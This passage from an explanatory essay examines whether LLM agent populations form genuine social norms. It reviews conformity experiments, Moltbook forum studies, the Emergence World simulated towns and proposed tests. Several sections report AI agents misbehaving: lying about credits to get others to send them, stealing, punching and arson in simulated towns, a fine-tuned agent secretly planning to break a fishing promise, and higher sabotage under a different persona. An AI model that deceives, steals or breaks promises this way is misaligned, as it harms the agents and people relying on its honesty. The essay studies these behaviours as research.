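Only the last statement suggests that the colleagues know more about the choice. The others give the model no new information about fruit or the room, so a concern for accuracy can't easily explain their effect. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a public vote but conformed much more when the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three Llama and GPT-5 models named in the results, reacted to none of the four statements.

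Bito and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. Through roughly the first 25 layers, making the vote public changed this activity in a different direction from telling the model that its colleagues had seen the room. Their analysis is preliminary, but it suggests that the same vote can have different causes inside the model.

Most of the models ran at or near zero temperature, which makes a model give almost the same answer every time, so the 120 repeats per condition reveal little about how the results would change with other questions or wordings. The model may also have been writing a plausible story about an employee, who would naturally hesitate before a performance review. Anagnou and Salge can accept that interpretation, because their definition requires only that the model act as if something is at stake.

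There was still no norm in this meeting, because the colleagues couldn't respond to the vote. But the same models could form one in a real population if agents praised those who went along and avoided those who didn't. A stake that began as emulation would then help maintain a norm among the agents themselves.

### Preference for AI text, and a crowded bar

Two other studies offer less certain evidence of emulated stakes. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports that models choosing between descriptions of products or papers mostly preferred those written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to those written by people. Anagnou and Salge interpret this as in-group preference and note that the models chose AI text more often than human raters did. But the models might prefer a style similar to their own, whoever the author is. An experimenter could test for in-group preference by keeping the text the same and changing only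 the stated author.

The preference could lead to a norm whatever its cause. If AI agents choose which products to buy and which papers to read, people who write without AI will lose out, which gives them a reason to start using it.

The other study uses the economist W. Brian Arthur's 1994 puzzle about a bar called El Farol that is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid around a simulated bar. Agents could message others nearby, and those inside the bar learned whether it was uncomfortably crowded, meaning that it held 12 or more agents. Nobody told the agents to go to the bar, but most went. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12.

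In one run, hashtags such as "#collaboration" spread through the group, and Takata and colleagues describe them as an emergent norm that encouraged agents to stay despite the crowding. The evidence for this is weak, because across the ten runs agents had begun to leave less often several steps before the first hashtag appeared. Takata and colleagues acknowledge that the hashtag probably didn't trigger the change, and suggest that it expressed an agreement already forming.

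The agents may also have recognised a famous puzzle, since the prompt named El Farol. Shortening the name to "Bar" did not fundamentally change the results, but Anagnou and Salge point out that a model could still have recognised the structure of the problem.

In a more informative comparison, a library replaced the bar and everything else stayed the same. The agents had gathered in groups before the bar filled up, but they entered the library individually, and the word "together" almost disappeared from their messages. Gathering beforehand isn't part of the puzzle's usual solution, so the difference probably reflects what GPT-4o had learned about bars and libraries.

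It is harder to say at which stage of training the agents became so sociable. Takata and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, not a model that had only been pre-trained, so fine-tuning for friendliness could be partly responsible. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) adds that they didn't vary the size of the model or systematically compare its performance with mathematical baselines.

### Why the text isn't the objective

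Suppose that the agents' behaviour at the bar came entirely from human text. It still wouldn't reduce to the training objective, as a small calculation shows. Take all the passages in a model's training text in which one person disagrees with a group, and let f be the share in which that person gives way. If the model predicts giving way with probability p, its average loss at that point in the passages is

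ℓ(p) = −f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is zero when p = f, so the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability of giving way equals how often people in the text give way. If f is 0.8, the best model predicts giving way with 80% probability, and if f is 0.2, with 20% probability. With natural logarithms, the lowest possible loss is about 0.50 in both cases. The two models would have the same loss formula and the same loss, but one would predict that dissenters usually give way and the other that they usually don't. If the models acted on those predictions, groups of one could easily develop different norms from groups of the other.

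A useful question about any disposition is whether a model trained on different text would still have it. A model would probably still copy repeated tokens, because nearly all writing contains repetition. Prediction loss and very general facts about language may therefore explain most of that habit. But a model could hardly learn to give way before a performance review from the writing of a society that had no bosses. The experiment with affordable and American cheese made this kind of comparison on a small scale.

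Even complete knowledge of the training text might not be enough to predict which norm a group of agents adopts. Human writing contains arguments for serving whoever came first and for serving whoever needs the least time, and a model can learn both norms without strongly preferring either. The agents' interactions can then determine which one they follow.

### Whether people are any different

People also learn most of their norms from others, often by imitation. Barrie and Törnberg themselves raise this parallel, citing the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that ideas from social science can enter and change the practices they describe. If a manager reads about a successful way to run meetings and her team adopts it, the team has a real norm even though it came from a book.

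Anagnou and Salge see three differences between what people and models inherit. Human concerns such as reputation probably evolved because they benefited people in groups that rewarded and punished their members, whereas a model copies the resulting behaviour into situations where it may serve no purpose. Parents, friends and colleagues also react to a person throughout life, while a model tested with a single prompt gets no reaction. Finally, pre-training and fine-tuning are much easier to manipulate separately than genes and culture.

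The second difference matters most for norms, but it depends on the situation and isn't permanent between people and machines. A child who copies a custom that nobody enforces any more still lives in the community that once enforced it, and the neighbours could start objecting again. But someone might learn from Victorian novels to leave a calling card when friends are out, even though her friends have never done this and don't care whether she does. Her habit is much like an emulated regularity, although she is human. If her friends took it up and began to resent visitors who left no card, it would become a norm among them, even though it came from novels.

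Fine-tuning complicates the comparison, because raters who reward a model's replies are reacting to its behaviour, much as a community does. Anagnou and Salge accept that this is a kind of social maintenance. But the rewards stop when training ends, and the raters don't belong to the population the model later joins. If the server agents wait their turn only because raters once rewarded politeness, they will keep waiting even when no other agent reacts to a queue-jump. If they wait because the others stop helping those who push ahead, the queue is a norm of their own, even if they first learned about queues from human text.

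## What long-running populations of agents show

A custom that agents enforce is hard to tell from one they brought with them, unless we watch long enough to see an agent break it and others react. In 2026, researchers studied two kinds of population that ran for days or weeks with no single game to play. On Moltbook, a public forum, AI agents could write about anything, and in Emergence World, groups of ten agents lived in simulated towns.

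### Conversation on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to watch. Within weeks the site had more than two million registered agents.

If these agents were forming shared norms, we might expect them to become more alike, or to change what they wrote when others reacted. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for both in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They used a program to convert each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The average post soon stopped changing from day to day, but individual posts stayed varied. Agents with at least ten posts changed only modestly between the first and second halves of their history, and they were as likely to move away from the forum's average as towards it.

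The researchers also tested whether agents learn from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the 30% with the best scores and the 30% with the worst, and compared both with the agent's next ten posts:

NP = [d(next, worst) − d(now, worst)] − [d(next, best) − d(now, best)]

Here d is the distance in meaning between the averages of two sets of posts, and "now" is the current ten posts. If an agent's distance from its best posts falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and its distance from its worst rises from 0.20 to 0.25, NP is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The real scores clustered around zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post had no visible effect either, since the agent's next twenty posts were no closer to that post than chance would predict.

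Li, Li and Zhou conclude that what an agent writes seems to depend on its model or initial prompt rather than on its contact with other agents. This favours the view that interaction adds little, but they measured the content and wording of posts, not whether agents follow rules. An agent could learn to stop advertising in a poetry community and keep writing about the same topics.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied a month of activity by about 148,000 agents and came to a very different conclusion. They sorted the posts in each of 189 larger submolts into groups of similar posts, then had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear norm. The model judged that at least one group did so in 130 of the submolts. They also found agents objecting to a flood of posts that created units of a digital token. These posts made up 57% of the month's total and 96%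 of those on 9 February. In submolts unrelated to such tokens, 886 posts discussed the flood, and 305 of them complained about it.

The recurring patterns are weak evidence of norms, since agents could write similar posts because they share a template or a script. The complaints are more interesting because they respond to a deviation. But a complaint helps maintain a norm only if it makes the deviation less likely, and Feng and colleagues counted complaints without measuring whether anyone stopped. A script that creates tokens presumably doesn't read the complaints. Complaints about spam are also common on human forums, so they could be another pattern that the agents imitate. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of privacy among agents, describes norm enforcement on Moltbook as inconsistent.

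### Where the two studies disagree

The clearest conflict is over votes, which Feng and colleagues say agents respond to strongly. For each agent, they found the post with the most upvotes and calculated the share of the agent's posts that came after it. This share tended to be above one half among more popular agents, which they interpret as a sign that success makes agents post more. But a popular early post could produce the same result without any response to reward. If an agent posts ten times at a steady pace and its third post happens to do best, its share is 0.7.

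Even if the effect is real, it needn't contradict the earlier finding, because an agent can post more often without changing what it writes about. Feng and colleagues also report that agents' writing drifted away from the personas in their profiles. The average similarity between an agent's profile and its writing fell from 0.509 on its first day to 0.476 by its seventh. The drop is small, and both studies used the same program to compare texts, so it fits reasonably well with the modest drift that Li, Li and Zhou found.

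The profiles had little to do with the posts. Feng and colleagues set a similarity threshold that only 5% of random pairings of profile and text would pass, and 5.8% of posts passed it when compared with their own agent's profile. If agents' writing comes from their initial prompts, as Li, Li and Zhou suggest it might, it must come from parts of the prompt that the profile doesn't show.

The two studies may also have detected influence that lasts for different lengths of time. Feng and colleagues found that early conflict in a thread made later conflict in that thread more likely, although a provocative subject could have caused both. Li, Li and Zhou found no trace of earlier contacts in what agents posted afterwards. We would expect this if other agents' words affect an agent mainly while those words are in its context. *Got a Secret?* similarly suggests that agents can be influenced by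 a community's norms without internalising them. In laboratory measurements of value drift, most disturbances also faded as they passed from agent to agent. A submolt could still keep a custom, because each visitor would read the earlier posts and imitate them, even if no visitor took the custom anywhere else.

Both studies found little sustained contact. In the *MoltNet* data, nearly two-thirds of posts received no comments, and only 2.9% of pairs commented on each other's posts. Li, Li and Zhou found no lasting leaders. When they asked agents to name influential users or posts, the answers didn't converge, and some references were made up.

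De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, studied about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns seen in human forums, such as attention to posts fading over time. Unlike in human forums, however, upvotes rose more slowly than the size of a discussion. A site's design can produce many such patterns, so they are weak evidence of whether its users have norms.

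### Who was doing the posting

The discussion so far assumes that the agents acted on their own. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested this by looking at when they posted. Many agents ran on a program called OpenClaw, which wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. A person can also tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes the timing less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.18. A score below 0.5 suggests that the agent acted alone, and a score above 1 suggests that a person was involved.

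Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to score, 26.5% seemed to act alone, 36.8% seemed to have human prompting, and the rest fell in between. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check on this, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as we would expect if irregular agents had attentive owners.

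However, the method will misclassify some agents. One that wakes every four hours but chooses not to post for a day might have gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours, which give a score of 1.04 without any human involvement. The shutdown could have had a similar effect if the calculation includes it, since ten gaps of four hours followed by one of 44 give a score of 1.5. Conversely, a person who posts through a timed script will look like an autonomous agent.

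Ning Li also traced six viral stories, including the agents' supposed consciousness and their invention of a religion about crustaceans. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with irregular accounts, one with a mixed account, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. These origins are good reason not to treat the stories as evidence of emergent norms, but they don't quite support the paper's claim that the stories were overwhelmingly human-driven.

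Human involvement makes both of the larger studies harder to interpret, since they describe Moltbook as a society of agents without human participants. An owner who sees a post do well may prompt the agent to write more, which would look like the agent responding to reward. Owners may also keep their agents on the same subjects, which would look like inertia. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Ning Li's data, so averages over comments may partly reflect a few bot farms.

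Human influence in conversations halved with every 0.65 levels of reply, so only about 12% would remain after two levels. Deep reply threads would therefore be the best place to look for norms that the agents developed themselves, but 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post.

Agents' shared customs on Moltbook may also come from the platform's instructions, since it gives agents a file that suggests what to do there. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), two earlier studies of Moltbook didn't trace agents' behaviour to such files. One took the rarity of toxic replies as a sign that the community regulated itself, but fine-tuning for politeness could also make such replies rare.

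Moltbook has changed since these early weeks. In February it introduced a test meant to keep people from posting as agents, although a person can have an AI solve it. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta agreed on 10 March 2026 to buy the platform and bring its team into Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The forum is still running, and by June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified human owner.

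### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems because one company ran every agent and recorded every action. The researchers planned to run five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Each of four towns used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same map, tools, rules and set of roles. Agents could talk, publish, vote on laws and earn credits, which they needed to buy energy. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also punch others, steal credits and burn buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

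The company's own report, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, confirms the crime counts that are usually quoted:

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 |
| All four models | 352 | 3 |

The figure for the mixed town is uncertain. Akkil and colleagues' counts of violations by each agent there add up to 237, and neither document explains the difference. The paper also gives two totals, 28 and 56, for the fires one agent set.

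A low crime count doesn't always mean that agents were following a norm. The GPT-5 mini agents committed only two crimes, but they never voted, failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within seven days. This looks like a failure of competence rather than a norm against violence. Violations made up 0.4% of all actions in their town, about the same rate as for the Grok agents in the mixed town.

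Poor planning may also have contributed to the deaths in the Grok town. Agents there could die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, so the violence didn't kill anyone directly. Thefts may have left victims unable to buy energy, but the crime count alone isn't enough to tell how many deaths came from theft and how many from poor planning.

The Claude agents had a count of zero but still broke the rule against deception. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against the credit records and found 18 cases in which Claude agents falsely claimed to have no credits, usually to get others to send some. That was more than in any other town, although many of these cases were the same lie told to several agents. The Claude town also lasted longer than some others, which gave its agents more time to lie.

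### Dispositions or company

The differences between the four single-model towns are the best evidence here for dispositions. Their agents had the same roles and rules, yet one town had no crimes and another had 683. The prompts alone can't explain that gap, but they did encourage conflict. According to the prompts, agents could gain influence by asserting dominance physically, but violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" was instructed to manufacture conflict, and the "intel specialist" to "take what you can". The models may have differed mainly in how they resolved these contradictory instructions.

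However, switching a town from Claude to Grok changes every agent's neighbours as well as the agent itself. Suppose two models are equally unlikely to start a fight, but one always hits back. A single punch could start a feud in that model's town but lead to no more fighting in the other's. The crime counts would then differ enormously because interaction had magnified one difference in disposition.

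Emergence AI reports that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" among other models in the mixed town, and suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. The detailed record is much milder than this description. Of the town's two Claude agents, Lovely committed no violations. Kade committed three, one threat and two thefts, all against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned Kade's home twice.

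Kade's response depended on what Flora did, so interaction mattered. But an agent that had learned a norm of theft would presumably steal from others too, and Kade took credits only from the agent that had attacked it. Claude may have had a disposition to retaliate all along, with nothing in the Claude town to trigger it. The difference between the towns could also be chance. Kade committed 3 violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 in the Claude town. At the mixed-town rate, we would expect about 1.3 violations in the Claude town, with roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing none. The nine other Claude agents also committed no violations, which makes chance less likely, but the evidence for a change still comes from a single quarrel.

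Grok's agents changed far more, with violations falling from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this drop to the more peaceful majority around them. Interaction could have had this effect, since much of the violence in the Grok town came in chains of retaliation. But in the mixed town, Grok played only three roles, and Gemini played Anchor and Flora, two of the three agents that had started the fighting in the Grok town. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change in which roles Grok played.

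The three Gemini agents in the mixed town also show that a model's name doesn't predict behaviour very well. Flora committed violations in 7.8% of its actions and Mira in 3.1%, but Anchor did so in only 0.6%, although it was the mediator with instructions to provoke conflict. Flora and Mira together accounted for 216 of the town's 237 violations, so the total isn't evidence of a norm that the population shared.

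According to Emergence AI, crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Those deaths are a simpler explanation than the one Akkil and colleagues suggest, that the population may have developed some internal restraint.

### What one run can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each condition "several times", without giving a number, and published figures from one run of each. They say the pattern was consistent across runs while the numbers varied, and they make no causal claims about the models. The consistency is some evidence that the models' dispositions matter. But without figures from the other runs, nobody can tell how much the crime counts vary by chance, whether the drop in Grok's violations would happen again, or whether two Claude towns would adopt the same customs. To separate the effects of dispositions from those of interaction, someone would have to repeat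 the runs while changing one agent's model at a time.

A later paper suggests that the variation could be large. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town and ran it 79 times across four studies, using only Grok agents. Runs with identical rules varied widely. In one study, a single agent whose prompt encouraged crime committed between 86% and 100% of the crimes in a run.

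The lack of repeated runs is especially frustrating in the Claude town, which produced the most interesting candidate for a norm. On the first day, its agents passed a law requiring public research claims to be testable. Agents later organised two experiments in which they deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react, and Akkil and colleagues say that the town's laws on testing claims rewarded this. The early vote may have made a kind of lying respectable, which would be a real effect of social history. But every agent's prompt also described science as the town's richest calling, and the scientist's role called for social experiments. If ten Claude towns all ran such experiments, the prompt and the model's dispositions would be the better explanation, whereas social history would be the better one if only the towns that had passed the law ran them.

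Agents that share a workload have a more practical reason to develop conventions, since they waste effort if two of them do the same job. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had developed shared signals for claiming, pausing and vetoing work. They did not study how these signals arose in training.

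## Tests that tell an emergent norm from a restated one

Agents' signals for claiming and vetoing work look like conventions, but nobody can tell from the messages alone whether the agents worked them out together or learned them in training. Finding out requires changing one part of the population's situation and checking whether the agents still use the same signals.

### Three tests for a norm

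Anagnou and Salge turn their definition of a norm into three questions about any group of agents:

1. Does behaviour become more alike across the population?
2. Does the pattern disappear when agents can no longer affect one another's stakes?
3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns?

A pattern is a norm if all three answers are yes. On the hypothetical server, an experimenter would count how many agents wait their turn each week, then make sure queue-jumpers get help like everyone else. Finally, the experimenter would start many new populations to see whether some adopt shortest-job-first.

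Each "no" leads to a different diagnosis. If behaviour never becomes more alike, there is no regularity to explain.

If the agents still wait their turn after the refusals stop, we need to know whether refusals ever kept the rule in place. If they did, Anagnou and Salge still count it as a norm, because people also keep following customs they have internalised. If they never did, one explanation is environmental scaffolding, in which the surroundings lead each agent separately to the same behaviour, as when a server rejects requests that arrive out of turn. The other is an emulated regularity, which human communities once maintained and the model copied from their writing.

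If the agents do maintain the pattern but every run ends the same way, Anagnou and Salge call it social scaffolding. Their example is high-frequency trading, with details from a 2015 study by Eric Budish and colleagues. A dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting the time to 8.5. A custom of trading more slowly couldn't last, because the first firm to speed up would profit and the others couldn't punish it. The race for speed would disappear if exchanges processed orders in batches instead, so the trading rules determine the outcome.

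Memory can make the test of maintenance misleading. If an experimenter gave agents in the letter game the same points whether or not they matched, the agents would still see five rounds of M in their prompts and might keep choosing M only because they were copying that text. Under Anagnou and Salge's rule, this would count as an internalised norm, since the agents once lost points for mismatches. Clearing the agents' memories would help distinguish copying from an internalised norm.

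A small number of repeated runs can mislead because a less common pattern may not appear in them. A pattern that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs, and less than a 1% chance of not appearing in a hundred. Attendance at the simulated bar settled at about the same level in all ten runs, but an alternative that occurs in one run in five would have about an 11% chance of not appearing in that many.

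The test of repeated runs also gives an odd result in Flint and colleagues' two-word game. Anagnou and Salge conclude that a convention stops being a norm once the group is so large that the same word wins every run, even if the other word would also be stable. Yet an agent that fails to match loses 50 points whether the group has ten members or ten thousand. Group size affects how predictable the outcome is, which matters for reduction, but it doesn't change how members treat a deviant.

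### Tests of where a norm comes from

A population can pass all three tests without revealing where its norm came from, as happens in the letter game. To find the source, an experimenter has to vary one candidate cause at a time.

The simplest test is to change the model and keep the interaction structure. The donor game experiments did this with whole populations, and only the Claude groups became markedly more generous. As with the simulated towns, replacing one agent at a time would reveal more.

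The reverse test keeps the model and changes the structure. Changing the network alone reversed GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". Changing the prompt is even easier. In one experiment on the spread of fake news, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. When *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated the experiment, about 56% of agents ended up believing the news with that instruction and 33% without it, so a large part of the apparent social effect came from the instruction.

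Experimenters can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, as researchers have done to study conformity. Anagnou and Salge recommend doing this in a real population, where agents can reward or punish one another. If the version without fine-tuning forms the same norm, fine-tuning isn't needed to explain it. They also suggest running each population once with explicit points and once with an instruction such as "get a good deal", which leaves the agent to decide what matters. Differences between the two runs would reveal stakes that the agents brought from training.

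To rule out memorised results, Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model has seen. They doubt that disguising a known game with unusual symbols would work, because a model could still recognise its structure. The arbitrary norms in Li and colleagues' NormGym are one way to provide unfamiliar material. *Reading the Room* (2026) adds that the agents must work out the norm from unexplained sanctions, because if the experimenter states it, the test only measures whether they follow instructions.

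Barrie and Törnberg also suggest strictly controlling the training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model pre-trained on 54 billion tokens of historical text, carefully cleaned to keep out later material. The fine-tuning answers also came from historical documents, so that a modern model couldn't introduce later knowledge. If the cleaning worked, the training data excludes Lewis on convention, Asch on conformity and all work on the naming game. It presumably includes descriptions of queues and manners, so a population of such models could show whether agents need training on modern social science to form a convention, but not whether they need training on human customs.

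Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, controlled the text more directly. They produced four matched sets of documents about the same 1,625 uses of AI chatbots, differing only in the main motive attributed to the users. They then fine-tuned copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on each set. In the test, groups of five agents shared a simulated lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately chose how much to catch, saw what the others had caught, and then talked. The remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons, so the lake would stay full if each agent caught 10 tons a month.

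Groups trained on documents about helpful users kept the fishery going for twelve months in 6 of 15 runs. Groups trained on documents about exploitative users never did, and lasted 1.1 months on average. Both kinds of training used the same loss formula and number of documents, so the difference came from the text, which described chatbot users, not agents sharing a lake. Groups of the original model survived in all five runs, so the extra training may have done some harm whatever its content.

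For agents already at work, Anagnou and Salge propose replaying logs. The agents that METR investigated could veto one another's work. If the records are complete enough, researchers could restore the state just before a dispute, then run the agents from there fifty times as normal and fifty times with vetoes blocked. If agents respected one another's claims equally often in both sets, vetoes weren't maintaining the practice at that point. The researchers would need the original model, its memory files and a simulation of whatever the agents had been working on.

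### Two models, two structures and 400 runs

Combining these tests is more informative than running them separately. Suppose a lab runs populations of twelve agents on the shared server, using either model A or model B. In the open structure, every agent reads the same message board, while in the local structure, each agent hears from only three fixed neighbours. The lab starts 100 new populations of each model in each structure and counts how many adopt first-come, while the rest adopt shortest-job-first. With 100 runs, the standard error is 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, so small gaps could be due to chance.

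One possible result points to dispositions:

| First-come, out of 100 runs | Open | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 94 |
| Model B | 7 | 5 |

First-come wins about half of the 400 runs, so someone who knows nothing else has about 1 bit of uncertainty about which rule will win. Knowing the model removes 0.69 bits, while knowing the structure removes almost nothing. To find out whether the training objective is responsible, the lab would have to vary the models' objective, design and training text separately.

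Another possible result points to structure:

| First-come, out of 100 runs | Open | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 6 |
| Model B | 93 | 8 |

Here, knowing the structure removes 0.65 bits of uncertainty, while knowing which model the agents run on removes none. The agents' dispositions still matter, since the agents must respond to the message board in some way, but the two models respond alike.

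The remaining possibility is that neither helps:

| First-come, out of 100 runs | Open | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52 | 49 |
| Model B | 47 | 51 |

Nearly the whole bit remains, so events within each run must have determined the rule. To check that this is path dependence and not chance late in the run, the lab could save one population after its first fifty jobs and continue it twenty times with new sampling draws. If nineteen of the continuations adopt first-come, and a population saved from another run nearly always adopts shortest-job-first, early history determined the rule. If the continuations split evenly, the rule was still unsettled after fifty jobs.

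Real results will often be mixed. Model A might adopt first-come in 90 open runs and 20 local ones, and model B in 30 open runs and 85 local ones. Knowing only the model, or only the structure, would then remove less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the norm, but knowing both would remove about 0.32. The other 0.67 bits would depend on what happened in each run. It would be a mistake to ask what percentage of such a norm comes from training, because the effect of changing the model depends on the structure.

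Baumann and Starnini found an interaction of this kind, although they varied the post, not the model. Their agents were much more likely to share a post about gun rights than any of the other three posts when only one of a few contacts had shared it. The gun rights post needed fewer initial sharers to reach half the population when agents had about two contacts each than when they had about five. The other three spread more easily with about five, so neither network was better for spreading all four posts.

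If first-come won nearly every run in all four cells, the experiment couldn't distinguish a disposition shared by both models from a feature shared by both structures. Two models trained on much the same human text might well produce that result.

### Measuring structure in the group

In the mixed case, the model and the structure together provide information that neither provides alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call this information synergistic. They distinguish it from redundant information, which several sources each provide, and unique information, which only one source provides. They argue that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the relevant outcome.

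*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used this idea to test groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten responded to a high total by lowering their guesses, they could easily make the next total too low, so it helped if they reacted differently.

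One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is the deviation of agent k's guess from an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and Σₖ sums over the ten agents. S is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when each is measured separately and the amounts are added.

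After correction for bias, the typical score was above zero under all three prompts that Riedl tried. But only about 3.5% of the 600 groups were individually significant, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. The evidence comes from pooling the groups, so we couldn't use this test to diagnose a single population.

Riedl also compared the results with shuffled data, made by shifting each agent's record in time. The shift preserves each agent's own habits but breaks its alignment with the others, so a result that remains after the shift doesn't come from coordination. On another measure, any three agents' guesses together helped to predict the group's next error only when the prompt gave agents personas and told them to think about what others might do. The model was the same throughout, so the prompt caused the difference. However, groups with that prompt were not significantly more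 successful at the game.

This measure is poorly suited to norms that make everyone behave alike. Suppose ten agents all play M throughout half of the runs and all play Q throughout the other half. The group's current letter gives 1 bit of information about its next letter, but so does each agent's letter, so S is 1 − 10 = −9 bits, a very low score for a convention that every agent always follows. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge more generally that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts provide only redundant information. The measure is more useful for norms that give agents different roles, such as a division of labour.

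A positive score also doesn't show where the structure came from. If training disposed a model's copies to divide up work the same way every time, the group might still score above zero. And the score depends on what the researcher counts as a part and as an outcome. Riedl and Rosas say the theory doesn't determine those choices.

### When a norm is also a value

Suppose the server agents have a first-come norm that passes every test so far. They might wait their turn only because they would otherwise lose the others' help, or they might treat waiting as the right thing to do. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a similar difference in *The Concept of Law* (1961). An observer can treat a red traffic light as a sign that cars will probably stop, while a driver who accepts the rule treats the light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who doesn't. Hart called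 the driver's attitude the internal point of view.

We can check whether an agent acts as if it had a point of view, even though we can't inspect that point of view. The simplest check is to observe the agent alone, but this doesn't suit every norm. Someone who drives on the right on an empty private road in Britain hasn't rejected the rule of driving on the left, because the rule has no purpose there. An agent that keeps honest records when nobody else will use them gives better evidence that it holds a value.

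An experimenter can also tell the agent that nobody is watching. For the models that conformed more in Bito and colleagues' named votes, their agreement seems to depend at least partly on who will see it. But capable models are hard to convince, since models often recognise experiments from their instructions.

A stronger test is to increase what an agent gives up by following the rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes training a language model on tasks that pair a goal with a rule, then making the goal more valuable than it ever was in training. An agent that weighs the goal against the rule in a fixed way will break the rule more often as the goal's value rises. An agent that responds the same way to all situations it considers the same kind will keep following the rule at the same rate. The experiment would also compare models that learned the rule socially before their other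 training with models that learned it afterward. Danger can lead models to disregard instructions. In a simulation that Anagnou and Salge cite, several models abandoned an assigned task when it required crossing a deadly zone, and compliance fell to 33%.

Moving an agent to a new population shows whether it follows a particular rule or whatever the locals do. Suppose an agent moves from a server where jobs run in order of arrival to one where the shortest job runs first. It might adopt the new rule at once, or it might keep to the old order and object when others don't. If it objects, the experimenter should clear its memory file and try again. If the agent then switches, it was keeping the old rule in its notes. Whether that rule was one of the agent's values depends on whether we count the file as part of the agent. People have no comparable file, so our ordinary idea of a value doesn't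 settle this.

Finally, an agent's acts should match its words. Anagnou and Salge warn that language models may apologise when others object and then carry on as before. Kumar and colleagues saw this when they put one agent trained on the exploitative documents among four copies of the original model. In one run, it took 30 tons of fish in the first month and promised to take 10 in future. It then privately planned to take 12, because it could pass off the excess as a mistake. Across the runs, it caught more than it had promised in 82% of the months that followed a promise. Someone who read only the public conversation would have thought the group had agreed on a limit.

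Passing these checks wouldn't show that the value arose through interaction. Developers try to train models to be honest in all these situations, and if they succeed, a population of these models will be honest from the start. A norm can also arise through interaction without becoming anyone's value. For example, drivers could keep to one side of the road only to avoid crashes.

### Whether the agents are only playing a part

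*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, argues that we should understand a chatbot as playing a character. Its training text contains many characters, and it continues one that fits the prompt and the conversation so far. On this view, an agent that keeps a promise even when doing so puts it at a great disadvantage may only be writing what an honourable character would do. A different prompt could produce a character who breaks the promise.

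In the research-sabotage test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name, so some of its good behaviour seems to depend on the character called Claude. An experimenter could test a norm the same way by changing the agent's name and persona while keeping the rule and payoffs the same. This would show whether the agent keeps the norm in every role or only in one, in which case the disposition is narrower than it looked.

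The objection is much weaker against the claim that a norm exists, because acting as if something is at stake is enough for Anagnou and Salge's definition. If twelve agents play characters who resent queue-jumpers and withhold help from them, a newcomer who jumps the queue still loses their help. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a role-played self-preservation instinct could do as much harm as a real one. So the objection is a good reason to doubt that passing Hart's kind of test shows that anything matters to the agent, but not to doubt that agents can maintain a norm.

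### How the main cases do

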